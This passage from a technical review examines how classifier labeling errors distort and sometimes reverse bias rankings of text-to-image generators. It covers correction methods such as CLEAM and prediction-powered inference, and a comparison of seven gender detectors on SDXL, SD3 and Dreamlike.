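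A labeler that tends to miss women thus improves the ranking of generators whose bias consists partly of drawing too many women, and one that tends to miss men does the same when the excess is men. Pooling the images would not help, because it would hide D's skews altogether.

### Different error rates for each generator

The examples so far assume that the labeler has the same recalls on both generators' pictures. Without that assumption, even the order of the shares can change. Suppose one generator draws 30% women and another draws 33%. The labeler recognizes 95% of the women in the first generator's clear portraits but only 80% in the second's moodier ones, and 98% of the men in both. The measured shares of women are then 29.9% and 27.7%. The second generator's true gap is smaller than the first's (0.17 versus 0.20), but its measured gap is larger (0.223 versus 0.201).

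These two generators are on the same side of every parity point, so they would have counted as safe under the earlier rule. Recall sometimes differs between generators in practice, and the differences can't be detected from the measured shares. Some labelers, including the detectors that Lyu and colleagues tested, discard unclear pictures before labeling the rest. This can distort the shares further if they discard more pictures of one gender.

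A study can still rule out some reversals if it can establish a minimum recall for the labeler. If the labeler recognizes at least 95% of each gender on every generator's pictures, each measured share is off by at most five percentage points, so two generators whose measured gaps differ by more than 0.10 must be in the right order. If the minimum is 80%, the gaps must differ by more than 0.40 to guarantee the order, and the largest possible gap is 0.50.

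This guarantee is based on the worst case for every error, so most rankings that fail the test will still be correct. But guaranteeing a close ranking requires a very accurate labeler. For example, a labeler would need a recall above 99% for both genders on every prompt to guarantee the order of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, which were only 0.022 apart in Lyu and colleagues' hand count.

### Three classes

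With two classes, a mislabeled picture can only go to the other class. With three or more, the effect also depends on where the mislabeled pictures go. Suppose a labeler handles Latino and Black faces perfectly but labels half of the White faces as Latino. CLIP came close to this in Onoda and colleagues' test. Here are two more invented generators:

| | E, true | E, measured | F, true | F, measured |
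|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Latino | 10% | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| Black | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Parity gap | 0.311 | 0.156 | 0.244 | 0.278 |

Generator E is more biased than F, but its measured gap is half its true gap because the labeler assigns some of its surplus White faces to a class that E rarely generates. For F, the same error adds to a class that is already too large. The ranking therefore reverses even though the labeler makes the same kind of error at the same rate for both generators.

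If a generator produced two-thirds White faces, one-third Black faces and no Latino faces, this labeler would measure each group's share as exactly one third. The measured gap would be 0, although the true gap is 0.222.

Labeling errors can also reverse the order of generators ranked by a single group's share. Generator E has 10% Latino faces, but its measured Latino share is 50%. A generator with 45% Latino faces and no White ones would have a measured share of 45%, so it would appear to draw fewer Latino people than E.

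### Running the formula backward

If the recalls are known, the errors can be undone. Teo and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2023 called CLEAM, short for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement. It treats each generated picture as an independent draw with four possible outcomes: a woman labeled correctly or wrongly, or a man labeled correctly or wrongly. Over a few hundred pictures, the measured share then varies in a roughly bell-shaped curve around the value that the straight-line formula gives. CLEAM sets the average measured share equal to that value and solves for p:

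estimated share = (measured share − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

For generator A, this gives (0.371 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 0.45, and for B it gives 0.58. The gaps are again 0.05 and 0.08, in the right order. With more classes, the same correction requires solving one equation per class. For generator E, the labeler marked 40% of the faces as White, but it recognizes only half of all White faces, so the true share is 80%. The missing 40% of faces were counted as Latino, and subtracting them from that count leaves 10%.

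Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

To get the interval, Teo and colleagues labeled 30 batches of 400 pictures, computed an ordinary 95% interval for the average measured share, and applied the formula to both ends. Dividing by the slope widens the interval, by a factor of only 1.3 for the invented labeler but 10 for a labeler with a slope of 0.1.

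To test the method, they needed generated pictures with known shares. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled about 9,000 pictures each from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin for gender and black hair. The study also collected gender labels for about 2,000 Stable Diffusion pictures from neutral prompts such as "A photo with the face of a person". These were the results for gender on StyleGAN2, where the hand-labeled share of women was 0.642:

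| Classifier | Average accuracy | Measured share | After CLEAM | Relative error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97% | 0.610 | 0.638 | 4.98% → 0.62% |
| MobileNetV2 | 96% | 0.607 | 0.637 | 5.45% → 0.78% |
| ResNet-34 | 95% | 0.596 | 0.634 | 7.17% → 1.25% |
| VGG-16 | 86% | 0.532 | 0.636 | 17.13% → 0.93% |

An error of 4.98% in the share produces a much larger error in the bias score. ResNet-18 gives a parity gap of 0.110, which is more than a fifth below the true gap of 0.142. Some earlier papers had claimed fairness improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%, measured in the same relative terms, and Teo and colleagues point out that these are smaller than the error of their own best classifier.

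CLEAM also worked on Stable Diffusion images labeled by CLIP. For the prompt ending in "an individual", the share was 18.6% by hand labeling, 20.3% by CLIP, and 18.7% after CLEAM corrected the CLIP figure.

The published 95% intervals do less well than the estimates. Across the two face generators, two attributes and four classifiers, they miss the hand-labeled share in 5 of 16 cases, when they should miss it in only about 1 in 20. A likely reason is that CLEAM treats the recalls as exactly known, although they are estimates and may differ on generated pictures.

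*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles part of this problem better by including uncertainty about the error rates in its intervals. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, estimated the model's error rates from a check on 164 pairs, and corrected the resulting shares with the same formula. To build each interval, the researchers redrew the papers 10,000 times, along with the two error rates. When the measured share is below the false positive rate, the formula gives a negative number, which they set to zero. Negative estimates can also easily occur for a race that a generator rarely draws.

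### Borrowed error rates

Redrawing the error rates accounts for chance variation in them, but it doesn't correct rates measured on the wrong images. CLEAM normally measures its recalls on labeled photographs, since its appeal is that nobody has to label the generated images.

Borrowing error rates from photographs worked in Teo and colleagues' tests. ResNet-18's recall for women was 0.947 on photographs and 0.940 on StyleGAN2's pictures. Using the actual rates instead of the borrowed ones reduced the average error for gender only slightly, from 0.90% to 0.68%. But the conditions were favorable. StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin were trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs, and the classifiers were trained on similar ones. For Stable Diffusion, the prompts asked for a face, and the study kept high-quality pictures. A neutral prompt for a welder or a surgeon may well produce a face covered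 by a visor or a mask, which could make the borrowed rates less accurate.

Suppose the invented labeler has a recall of 0.95 for women on photographs but only 0.80 on the pictures from A and B. A researcher who corrects with 0.95 gets estimated shares of 37.7% for A and 48.6% for B, which give gaps of 0.123 and 0.014. The ranking is still wrong, and B now looks better than it did without correction.

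Taking the rates from another generator carries the same risk. In Sambandham and Schön's test on FLUX.1-dev portraits, DeepFace had a recall of 98.8% for one gender and about 93% for the other. A correction requires both numbers, but these describe only one generator's pictures. DeepFace was much less accurate on pictures from the eight generators that Wei and colleagues tested.

The clearest evidence of how badly this can go comes from language models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied a setup with the same algebra, in which one language model marks another's answers as right or wrong. The models under test, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the comparison came out as follows:

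| Method | Gemma's lead (true value +0.048) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| Human-labeled subset for each model (tuned) | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

Correcting with shared error rates made a wrong result much worse, and the interval did not show the problem. The judge marked Qwen's answers far more accurately than Gemma's, with a slope (a + b − 1) of 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The correction divides by the slope, so a small slope magnifies any mismatch. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also gave a result in the wrong direction, at −0.218.

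Fiedler recommends reporting the two models' slopes and the difference between them, each with an interval. A clear difference is a reason not to share error rates, but the lack of one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. For example, the slopes didn't clearly differ on mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 0.089 with an interval that excluded zero.

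Gender classifiers for clear portraits are far better than these judges. ResNet-18's slope is 0.93, so the formula barely magnifies a mismatch. The slopes can be much lower for race, which makes the risk from a mismatch greater.

### Correcting from a human-labeled subset

The alternative is to have people label a random subset of each generator's own pictures. With 1 for a woman and 0 for a man,

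estimated share = labeler's share over all pictures + average of (human label − labeler's label) over the subset

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named the general method and notes that survey statisticians already knew this version as the difference estimator. The estimator makes no assumption about how the labeler errs. The errors can depend on the prompt, the style or the lighting, because the subset contains the same mixture as the rest of the pictures. The subset must be a random sample of everything the generator drew, including any pictures the labeler would discard.

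Suppose the labeler labels 37.1% of 10,000 pictures from generator A as women. People and the labeler then each label another 200 pictures from A. People count 90 women and 110 men. The labeler mislabels 18 of the women as men and 2 of the men as women, so it underestimates the share of women by (18 − 2) / 200, or 8 percentage points. The corrected share is 37.1 + 8 = 45.1%.

The 95% interval is 1.96 times the square root of two terms added together: the variance of the differences divided by 200, and the variance of the labels divided by 10,000. Here is how it compares with the other options for the same pictures:

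| Method | Estimated share of women (true value 45%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler alone | 37.1% | ± 0.9 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 45.0% | ± 6.9 points |
| Formula, recalls from the 200 labels | 45.1% | ± 5.2 points |
| Labeler plus average difference | 45.1% | ± 4.3 points |

Using the labeler alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but it is the only interval that does not contain the true value. The formula works here because its recalls were measured on A's own pictures, but it is less precise than adding the difference.

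In generator B's subset, the labeler misclassifies 23 of the 116 women as men and 2 of the 84 men as women. The average difference is 0.105, so the same correction gives a share of women of 47.2% + 10.5% = 57.7%, give or take 4.8 points. The corrected gaps are 0.049 for A and 0.077 for B, which puts the two generators in the right order.

The order is right, but the evidence for it is weak. Given the two intervals, B could easily be the less biased generator. The correction removes the systematic error, but distinguishing a true difference as small as 0.03 between the gaps from chance would still take about 1,100 human labels per generator. Without the labeler, it would take about 2,100.

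### Later tests and refinements

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, in large samples, adding the average difference is always more precise than the formula unless the labeler is perfect. They also tested both methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, with language models as the labelers and human labels for 10% of the votes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average 90% interval was 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the formula, which makes it nearly useless, and 0.35 to 0.44 wide with the average difference.

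The contrast is so large because the labelers were inaccurate, with slopes between 0.14 and 0.46, and only 40 to 50 votes had human labels. The two methods differ much less with a good gender classifier, as in the example with generator A.

A tuned version, known as PPI++, gives the labeler less weight when it is unreliable. In place of the simple sum, it uses

estimated share = human share in the subset + λ · (labeler's share over all pictures − labeler's share in the subset)

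Setting λ = 1 gives the untuned method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the labeler. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the labeler is biased, and that with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as the human labels alone. In Chen, Lu and colleagues' test, tuning λ cut the interval's width to between 0.27 and 0.30.

For generator A, the best λ is about 0.8, and using it would shrink the interval only from 4.3 points to about 4.2. Tuning matters more for race. If a class makes up half the pictures and the labeler is wrong about it more than roughly a quarter of the time, the untuned estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone.

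Labeling a subset for one generator and using it for all the others saves work, but Fiedler shows that it gives up the method's advantage. Such an estimate is unbiased only when λ = 1 / (a + b − 1), which turns it back into the formula, including the assumption that the labeler makes the same errors on every generator. Even with a separate subset for each generator, the estimate can be far off if the labeler is very poor. In the biology test, the tuned method got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at about three times its true size.

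The human labels also limit the result, because the correction recovers what the annotators would have counted and leaves their disagreements in the estimate. This matters little for gender in clear portraits, but it is a serious problem for race, on which annotators often disagree. Dong and Wang ask whose perception counts, and a ranking based on one group's labels may not match a ranking based on another's.

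### From corrected shares to bias scores

Both methods correct a share, and a bias score then takes its distance from parity. This last step creates two difficulties.

Correction is harder for scores that average over prompts. In the example, 200 human labels were enough to correct generator A's overall share reasonably well. Spread over 100 prompts, they come to two per prompt, which is far too few to correct each prompt's share before taking the absolute value. A study could assume that the labeler errs equally on all prompts, but it would then again be applying error rates measured on some pictures to others, this time from nurses to engineers. With only 20 pictures per prompt, as in Lyu and colleagues' study, labeling all of them by hand may be simpler.

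Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance which gender each prompt's stereotype favors. They can then count a man as +1 and a woman as −1 for "engineer", and the reverse for "nurse". The average over all pictures measures how strongly the generator follows the stereotypes, and a single random subset can correct it because the score no longer takes an absolute value for each prompt. However, a prompt that unexpectedly skews against its stereotype would lower the score instead of raising it.

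The other difficulty is that noise looks like bias in small samples, even without labeling errors. If a generator is perfectly balanced but its corrected share has a standard error of 3.5 points, its measured gap will average about 0.03. *DefaultShift* (2026), an audit of text-to-image models modified to run faster, simulated this for a closely related score, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. At a sample size of 64, the raw score averaged 0.197 when there was no real difference, while an adjusted version averaged 0.008.

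In that simulation, the raw scores still ranked the cases almost perfectly. The inflation distorts a ranking more when it differs between generators. A generator with 100 human labels has a noisier corrected share than one with 1,000, which alone tends to make it look more biased. Every generator should therefore get the same number of pictures and the same number of human labels. However, if the labeler is much less accurate on one generator's pictures, that generator needs more human labels to reach the same precision.

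## Gender rankings: seven detectors on the same images

Lyu and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether gender rankings change with the labeler. They ran seven labelers, which they call detectors, on their 6,000 hand-labeled images from SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and Dreamlike. The prompts, images and score stayed the same, so any change in the order comes from the detector. Five detectors agreed with the human order wherever they ranked one generator above another, and two did not.

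### How firm is the human ranking?

Three of the researchers first worked out labeling rules using 150 of the images. Two annotators then labeled the whole set independently and met to discuss their disagreements. Pictures they still could not agree on counted as unusable, as did pictures of crowds, empty scenes and people facing away.

Unusable images made up 18.3% of SDXL's images, 12.0% of Dreamlike's and 7.2% of SD3's. Excluding them reverses the ranking of SD3 and SDXL by share of men. Men appear in 72.8% of all SD3 images and 68.8% of all SDXL images, but in 78% of SD3's usable images and 84% of SDXL's.

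Dreamlike's bias score is 0.631 even though its share of men is only 56%, because some prompts produce mostly men and others mostly women. For example, all of its usable images of plumbers show men, and all of its images of real estate agents show women.

The human scores also vary by type of prompt (higher is more biased):

| Prompts | SDXL | SD3 | Dreamlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professions (40) | 0.907 | 0.861 | 0.713 |
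| Personality traits (30) | 0.649 | 0.593 | 0.560 |
| Activities (10) | 0.802 | 0.755 | 0.500 |
| Objects (10) | 0.572 | 0.706 | 0.724 |
| Places (10) | 0.576 | 0.619 | 0.554 |
| **All 100 prompts** | **0.752** | **0.730** | **0.631** |
| Equal weight for each type | 0.701 | 0.707 | 0.610 |

The last row is calculated from the other figures and does not appear in the paper. In that row, SD3 is narrowly ahead of SDXL, so the order of the top two depends on how many prompts of each type the study included.

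Lyu and colleagues give no confidence intervals in the paper or its supplement, but the supplement lists the human score for every prompt, which is enough to calculate them. SDXL's lead of 0.022 has a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.08, so another set of similar prompts could easily put SD3 first. SDXL is more lopsided on 38 prompts and SD3 on 33, with ties on the rest. SD3's lead over Dreamlike is only slightly firmer, at 0.099 with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.18.

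A detector that swaps SDXL and SD3 therefore ranks them incorrectly on these 6,000 images, but nobody knows which generator is more biased in general. Placing Dreamlike above SD3 is a more serious error.

### The detectors and their scores

Three of the detectors use the same CLIP model:

- Plain CLIP labels every picture as male or female, with no filter.
- CLIP-Prob comes from Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. It drops pictures in which a face detector finds no face, and then those for which CLIP is less than 90% confident of the gender.
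- CLIP-Uncertain comes from Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* It drops pictures that are closer to "a photo of an object" than to "a photo of a person", and it adds a third description, for a person of uncertain gender.

Lyu and colleagues asked BLIP-2, a vision-language model, whether the person in each image looked like a male or a female. Face++ is an online face-analysis service from Megvii. MiVOLO finds and crops the whole person before classifying, while FairFace uses only the face.

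| Labeler | SDXL | SD3 | Dreamlike | Order, most biased first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.631 | SDXL, SD3, Dreamlike |
| FairFace | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.596 | same |
| MiVOLO | 0.759 | 0.716 | 0.613 | same |
| BLIP-2 | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.662 | same |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 0.813 | 0.764 | 0.718 | same |
| Face++ | 0.768 | no result | 0.594 | same for these two |
| CLIP | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.600 | **SD3, SDXL**, Dreamlike |
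| CLIP-Prob | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.801 | SDXL, **Dreamlike, SD3** |

Lyu and colleagues point out that CLIP-Prob overstates Dreamlike's bias by 27%, moving it from third place to second. The scores also show a reversal they do not highlight: plain CLIP ranks SD3 above SDXL. Face++ returned no predictions for SD3's images, so it could not have ranked all three generators.

### Why the most accurate detector ranks badly

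CLIP-Prob is also the most accurate of the seven detectors. It correctly labels 98.2% of the usable images it keeps, and it does better on women than any of the others. Its drawback is that it keeps few images.

| Detector | Usable images kept | Unusable images removed | Recall, men | Recall, women | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 97.5% | 90.2% | 95.5% |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% | 98.2% |
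| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2% | 45.1% | 96.5% | 37.4% | 78.3% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7% | 38.3% | 98.8% | 88.3% | 96.6% |
| Face++ | 97.9% | 71.2% | 98.1% | 77.1% | 91.6% |
| MiVOLO | 98.9% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 81.4% | 94.0% |
| FairFace | 98.4% | 71.6% | 98.7% | 88.3% | 95.8% |

Accuracy covers only the images a detector keeps, so a detector can raise its accuracy by discarding the hard ones. CLIP-Prob discarded 4,244 usable images and kept about 1,000. With three generators and 100 prompts, that leaves an average of 3.3 images per prompt for each generator, down from 20.

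Seshadri and colleagues checked their labels before using the method. Seven people labeled 200 pictures, and CLIP matched the majority label 98% of the time. Such a check can show that the labels are right, but not that the remaining pictures are numerous or typical enough to measure a generator's bias.

### The small-sample floor

Lyu and colleagues attribute CLIP-Prob's poor scores to the heavy filtering. They do not explain why losing images would raise the scores, though a short calculation can show this.

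A perfectly balanced generator, which picks men and women by coin toss, still scores 0.5 on average when only three images of a prompt survive. Of the eight equally likely sequences of three, two are all men or all women and score 1. The other six split two to one and score 1/3, so the average is (2 × 1 + 6 × 1/3) / 8 = 0.5. With a single surviving image, the score is always 1.

For larger numbers of images n, this floor is roughly 0.8 / √n. It matters much less for a generator that really is lopsided, as these expected scores show:

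| Images per prompt | Balanced (true score 0) | 70% men (true score 0.40) | 90% men (true score 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.176 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Losing images therefore raises the scores of the least biased generators the most, which brings the generators' scores closer together. The human scores span 0.121, while CLIP-Prob's span 0.026.

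The floor calculation also works for the actual prompts. With three images, a prompt's expected score is (1 + s²) / 2, where s is its true score. Using the human scores for s and averaging over all prompts gives about 0.83 for SDXL, 0.81 for SD3 and 0.76 for Dreamlike. CLIP-Prob's scores were 0.820, 0.794 and 0.801. Random loss of images would therefore account for all of the rise for SDXL and SD3 and about three quarters of it for Dreamlike.

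It does not explain the swap, since Dreamlike would still come last. The filter may remove more of one gender than the other on some of Dreamlike's prompts, or the swap may be due to chance. With about three images per prompt, the difference between two generators' scores has a standard error of around 0.04. Dreamlike and SD3 differ by only 0.007 under CLIP-Prob, so they are best treated as tied on that measure.

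Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved a more general version of the problem in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. They showed that when a model's accuracy is compared across social groups, averages of the absolute differences are too high whenever the underlying figures are noisy. They also warn against the usual remedy, bootstrapping, which recomputes a score on many random redraws of the data to get an interval. Each redraw adds its own noise, so the interval is centered too high and often misses the true value.

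### Avoiding the floor

CLIP-Prob's filter was less risky in its original setting, where Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 images per prompt, than in Lyu and colleagues' study, which applied it to 20 images. Two of Seshadri and colleagues' four prompt wordings also asked for a face or a portrait. Even if only 19% of their 500 images had passed the filter, 95 would have remained, giving a floor of about 0.08.

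The simplest protection is to require a minimum number of images. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) generated 200 images per prompt and dropped a prompt for a generator if fewer than 100 remained, which again keeps the floor near 0.08. However, different generators then lose different prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large kept 476 of the 500 prompts about objects, but FLUX kept only 395. A fair ranking would use only the prompts kept for every generator. This hardly matters for occupations, where the same two generators kept 570 and 574 of the 575 prompts.

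The score also depends on how the prompts are combined. Lyu and colleagues credit their score to Bansal and colleagues, who add up the male-female differences over all prompts and then divide by the total number of labeled images. Lyu and colleagues instead divide within each prompt and then average. If a filter leaves 12 men and 8 women for "engineer" and one woman for "nurse", averaging the prompts gives (0.20 + 1) / 2 = 0.60, while the older formula gives (4 + 1) / 21 = 0.24. The older formula stops a prompt with one surviving image from counting as much as a prompt with 20, though it doesn't remove the floor.

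A third option is to square each prompt's score, because the noise in a square has a simple correction. If s is the measured score from n images, then

corrected squared score = (n · s² − 1) / (n − 1)

For a generator that picks gender by coin toss, this measure averages zero whether n is 3 or 300, provided the images that remain are a random sample. It can be negative for a single prompt, so it is only useful as an average over many prompts.

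### Pictures with nobody to label

Plain CLIP has the opposite fault of assigning a gender to every image, including the 749 or so unusable ones, some of which contain no person.

Suppose a generator draws 16 men for "plumber" and four pictures of pipes. The correct score is 1. If CLIP labels two of the pipe pictures male and two female, the score falls to (18 − 2) / 20 = 0.80. Labels for empty or crowded scenes lower the score whenever they are less one-sided than the labels for the usable pictures, even if they aren't random.

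This would lower SDXL's score most because it has the most unusable images, and the figures are consistent with this. SDXL has about 2.5 times as many unusable images as SD3, and CLIP lowers its score by 0.066, compared with 0.029 for SD3. The difference is enough to reverse their order. Lyu and colleagues do not offer this explanation for the reversal, but they identify CLIP's lack of any filter as a source of its errors.

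### The right order for the wrong reason

CLIP-Uncertain is by far the least accurate detector, but it still ranks the three generators correctly. It recognizes only 37% of the women in the pictures it keeps. It has no parity point in the error model, because at these error rates even a generator that drew only women would appear to draw 63% men. Its score can therefore reflect little besides how many men a generator draws.

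CLIP-Uncertain happens to match the human bias ranking on these images because SDXL, the most biased in that ranking, has the largest share of men, and Dreamlike, the least biased, has the smallest. If a fourth generator drew only women for every prompt, CLIP-Uncertain would give it a score of about 0.25 and rank it as the least biased, even though it would be as biased as possible.

FairFace, MiVOLO and Face++ show a milder form of the same pattern. All three miss more women than men. They also score SDXL slightly too high and Dreamlike too low, as expected when much of Dreamlike's bias consists of drawing too many women. FairFace widens the gap between the two from 0.121 to 0.167, so its error reinforces their ranking.

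A close overall score can also hide large errors on individual prompts. Lyu and colleagues measured this with a signed score, which runs from −1 for all women to +1 for all men, and averaged each detector's distance from the human value:

| Detector | SDXL | SD3 | Dreamlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 0.092 | 0.053 | 0.108 |
| Face++ | 0.112 | no result | 0.175 |
| CLIP | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.150 |
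| MiVOLO | 0.158 | 0.073 | 0.209 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.245 | 0.188 | 0.298 |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 0.257 | 0.389 | 0.532 |
| CLIP-Prob | 0.503 | 0.526 | 0.443 |

If all 20 images for a prompt are usable, mislabeling one changes the signed score by 0.1. MiVOLO's overall score for Dreamlike is only 3% too low, but on a typical Dreamlike prompt its error is equivalent to mislabeling two of the 20 images. FairFace has the smallest error for every generator, so it is the best of the seven for studying particular occupations.

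### CLIP-Enhance

Lyu and colleagues concluded that face detectors are good at throwing out unusable pictures and that CLIP is good at recognizing gender, so they combined the two. Their detector, CLIP-Enhance, works in four steps:

1. The face detector that FairFace uses removes pictures without a clear face.
2. An object detector called YOLOv8 draws a box around each person. If the second-largest box has more than half the area of the largest, the picture is dropped as showing several people.
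3. The picture is cropped to the main person.
4. CLIP labels the crop as male or female.

CLIP-Enhance gives scores of 0.756 for SDXL, 0.721 for SD3 and 0.628 for Dreamlike. All three are within 1.3% of the human scores and rank the generators in the same order. CLIP-Enhance keeps 97.5% of the usable images, removes 82.9% of the unusable ones and has an accuracy of 97.1%. It also has the smallest errors on individual prompts, between 0.048 and 0.073. FairFace is closer to the human score only for SD3 overall.

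The result supports the idea that unusable images caused plain CLIP's reversal. The classifier is the same in both cases, and SDXL returns to first place once most of those images are removed. Cropping may also have contributed to the change.

These figures probably overstate how well CLIP-Enhance performs, because Lyu and colleagues designed it after studying how the other detectors failed on these 6,000 images and then tested it on the same ones. A rule such as the one about half the area may suit these three generators better than other generators. The detector also uses the study's binary definition of gender. All three generators are open models; the researchers left out DALL-E 3 because of the cost.

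The benefit of a better filter also depends on the prompts. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) used six generators, including SDXL, to draw hospital staff. Of the 15,000 images labeled by hand, only 68 (about 0.5%) could not be classified as male or female. Masked faces were settled by majority vote, and each unusable image was replaced with a newly generated one, which kept every sample at 100 images. A filter has little to remove from images this clear, and later comparisons of labelers on clear portraits found almost total agreement on gender.

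## Race, age and eyeglasses: where the labels themselves differ

Two labelers that agree almost perfectly on gender can disagree on about half of the race labels for the same pictures. Gaintseva and colleagues found this when they compared CLIP's labels with those of two people and of GPT-4o, a VLM from OpenAI. They had mostly used CLIP to measure the effect of EquiSteer, their method for adjusting a generator's internal signals so that neutral prompts produce a more even mix of people.

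The two annotators, who worked in the researchers' lab, each labeled 600 pictures from SDXL and SANA, 200 each for gender, race and eyeglasses. They did not know whether a picture came from the original generator or the EquiSteer version, and they could answer "uncertain". GPT-4o had the same answer options. It matched each annotator on about 98% or more of the gender and eyeglasses labels. On race, it matched one annotator on 95% of the pictures and the other on 83% to 86%. The researchers judged this agreement good enough to use GPT-4o as the reference for a larger set of about 1,600 pictures per attribute and generator.

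The agreement figures in the table cover original and EquiSteer pictures together, while the parity gaps (higher is more biased) cover only the original generators.

| Attribute | CLIP and GPT-4o agree, SDXL / SANA | CLIP: SDXL | CLIP: SANA | GPT-4o: SDXL | GPT-4o: SANA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 98.4% / 99.7% | 0.399 | 0.474 | 0.415 | 0.480 |
| Race | 59.5% / 45.7% | 0.145 | 0.216 | 0.243 | 0.286 |
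| Age | 71.7% / 73.1% | 0.274 | 0.382 | 0.263 | 0.394 |
| Body type | 54.1% / 56.0% | 0.327 | 0.392 | 0.257 | 0.365 |
| Eyeglasses | 67.8% / 87.1% | 0.282 | **0.309** | **0.289** | 0.269 |

SANA is the more biased generator on gender, race, age and body type, whichever labeler is used. Only the eyeglasses ranking reverses when the labeler changes. Labelers can therefore disagree on many individual pictures and still produce the same ranking, as CLIP and GPT-4o do on body type, where they give the same label to little more than half of the pictures.

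### The same order on race, for different reasons

If we treat GPT-4o's labels as correct, most of CLIP's race errors are on White faces. Its recall for White was 0.26 on SDXL images and 0.05 on SANA images. It labeled most of the White faces it missed as Latino or Asian.

The likely cause is the way people write captions. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) describes earlier work by Wolfe and Caliskan, who found that CLIP tends to associate White faces with the plain word "person" and other faces with words for their race. If captions seldom mention that someone is White, "a photo of a White nurse" is a poor match for a picture of one. Gaintseva and colleagues also used only one description per class. Onoda and colleagues averaged eight descriptions for White and reached a recall of 0.52, though on real photographs.

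Both original generators draw mostly White people. CLIP rarely labels them White, which makes the generators look more diverse and CLIP's race gaps smaller than GPT-4o's. But CLIP's gap for SANA is still 0.216. The annotators labeled 66% of SANA's pictures White. With a recall of 0.05, CLIP would recognize White people in only about 3% of the pictures, so the surplus it measures must consist mostly of Latino or Asian labels. SANA is further from equal shares than SDXL under both CLIP and GPT-4o, but the group it appears to draw too often would depend on the classifier. The parity gap doesn't show this difference because it measures only the distance from equal shares.

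SANA's lead over SDXL also varies widely within the paper. In the main results, CLIP's race gaps are 0.178 for SANA and 0.172 for SDXL, a difference of 0.006. In the classifier check, the difference is 0.071. The check left out every picture for which GPT-4o answered "uncertain", about a fifth of the race set, and this may explain part of the change.

The human labels put the two generators almost level as well, at 0.192 for SDXL and 0.198 for SANA. They cover 50 original pictures from each:

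| | SDXL | SANA |
|---|---|---|
| White | 68% | 66% |
| Latino | 18% | 11% |
| Asian | 3% | 23% |
| Indian | 8% | 0% |
| Black | 3% | 0% |
| Parity gap, five classes | 0.192 | **0.198** |
| Parity gap, White and Latino merged | **0.305** | 0.260 |

The last row recalculates bias after merging White, Latino and Middle Eastern people into one class, as *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* does. This makes SDXL the more biased generator, even though no picture was relabeled. Fifty pictures are too few to say which order would hold up, but a race ranking this close depends on the class list at least as much as on the labeler.

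### Eyeglasses: a small but real reversal

The parity gap means little as a measure of fairness for eyeglasses, because there is no reason that exactly half of all pilots should wear them. Eyeglasses are still useful for testing labelers because people hardly ever disagree about whether someone is wearing them. The two annotators' kappa was 0.98 on SDXL's images and 1.00 on SANA's.

Gaintseva and colleagues added a third labeler for this attribute, a smaller VLM called BLIP. SANA scores as more biased than SDXL with CLIP (0.309 against 0.282), but less biased with BLIP (0.234 against 0.270) and GPT-4o (0.269 against 0.289). The researchers used these figures to choose BLIP over CLIP. Their table shows the reversal, but they did not comment on it.

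BLIP's and GPT-4o's eyeglasses labels are more believable than CLIP's. BLIP and GPT-4o gave the same label to 94% of SDXL's pictures and 97% of SANA's. CLIP correctly labeled 96% of the people without glasses for both generators, but only 48% of those with glasses for SDXL and 79% for SANA.

Unequal recalls shift the share of people with glasses at which a generator looks balanced. For SANA, 61% of the people would have to wear glasses before CLIP measured an even split. For SDXL, no share would be high enough, because CLIP would find glasses on only 48% of the people even if everyone wore them. The shift makes a profession where few people wear glasses look more skewed than it is, and can make one where many do look more balanced. These two effects apparently cancel on SDXL, where CLIP's gap is almost the same as GPT-4o's, but on SANA CLIP's gap is 0.04 too high, which is enough to swap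 the order.

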